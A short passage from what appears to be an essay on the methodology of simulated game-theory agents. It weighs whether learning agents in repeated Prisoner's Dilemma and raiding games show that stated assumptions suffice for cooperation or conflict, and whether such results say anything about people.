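A better reply from modellers is that a game can test whether stated assumptions are enough to produce an outcome. For example, the LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in most runs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a counterexample to the claim that self-interested players without a ruler must end up fighting, and it requires no data about people. Arnold's position allows for this, because a counterexample shows that something is logically possible. The dispute is over how often such proofs are useful, and they are most useful when someone has actually made the general claim being refuted.

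Modellers are right about this as long as they state all their assumptions. Long's plain Q-learners don't show that self-interest is enough to cause a war, because they also had far too little experience to learn the game, and the rules sometimes forced them to raid. Arnold is right that even a complete list of assumptions would not show that the result holds for people. That takes an experiment like Kimbrough's. Kimbrough's revised agents show that returning favours and seeking higher earnings are enough to sustain mutual taking once players know about it. They don't show how people came to invent it, because Kimbrough supplied the idea.
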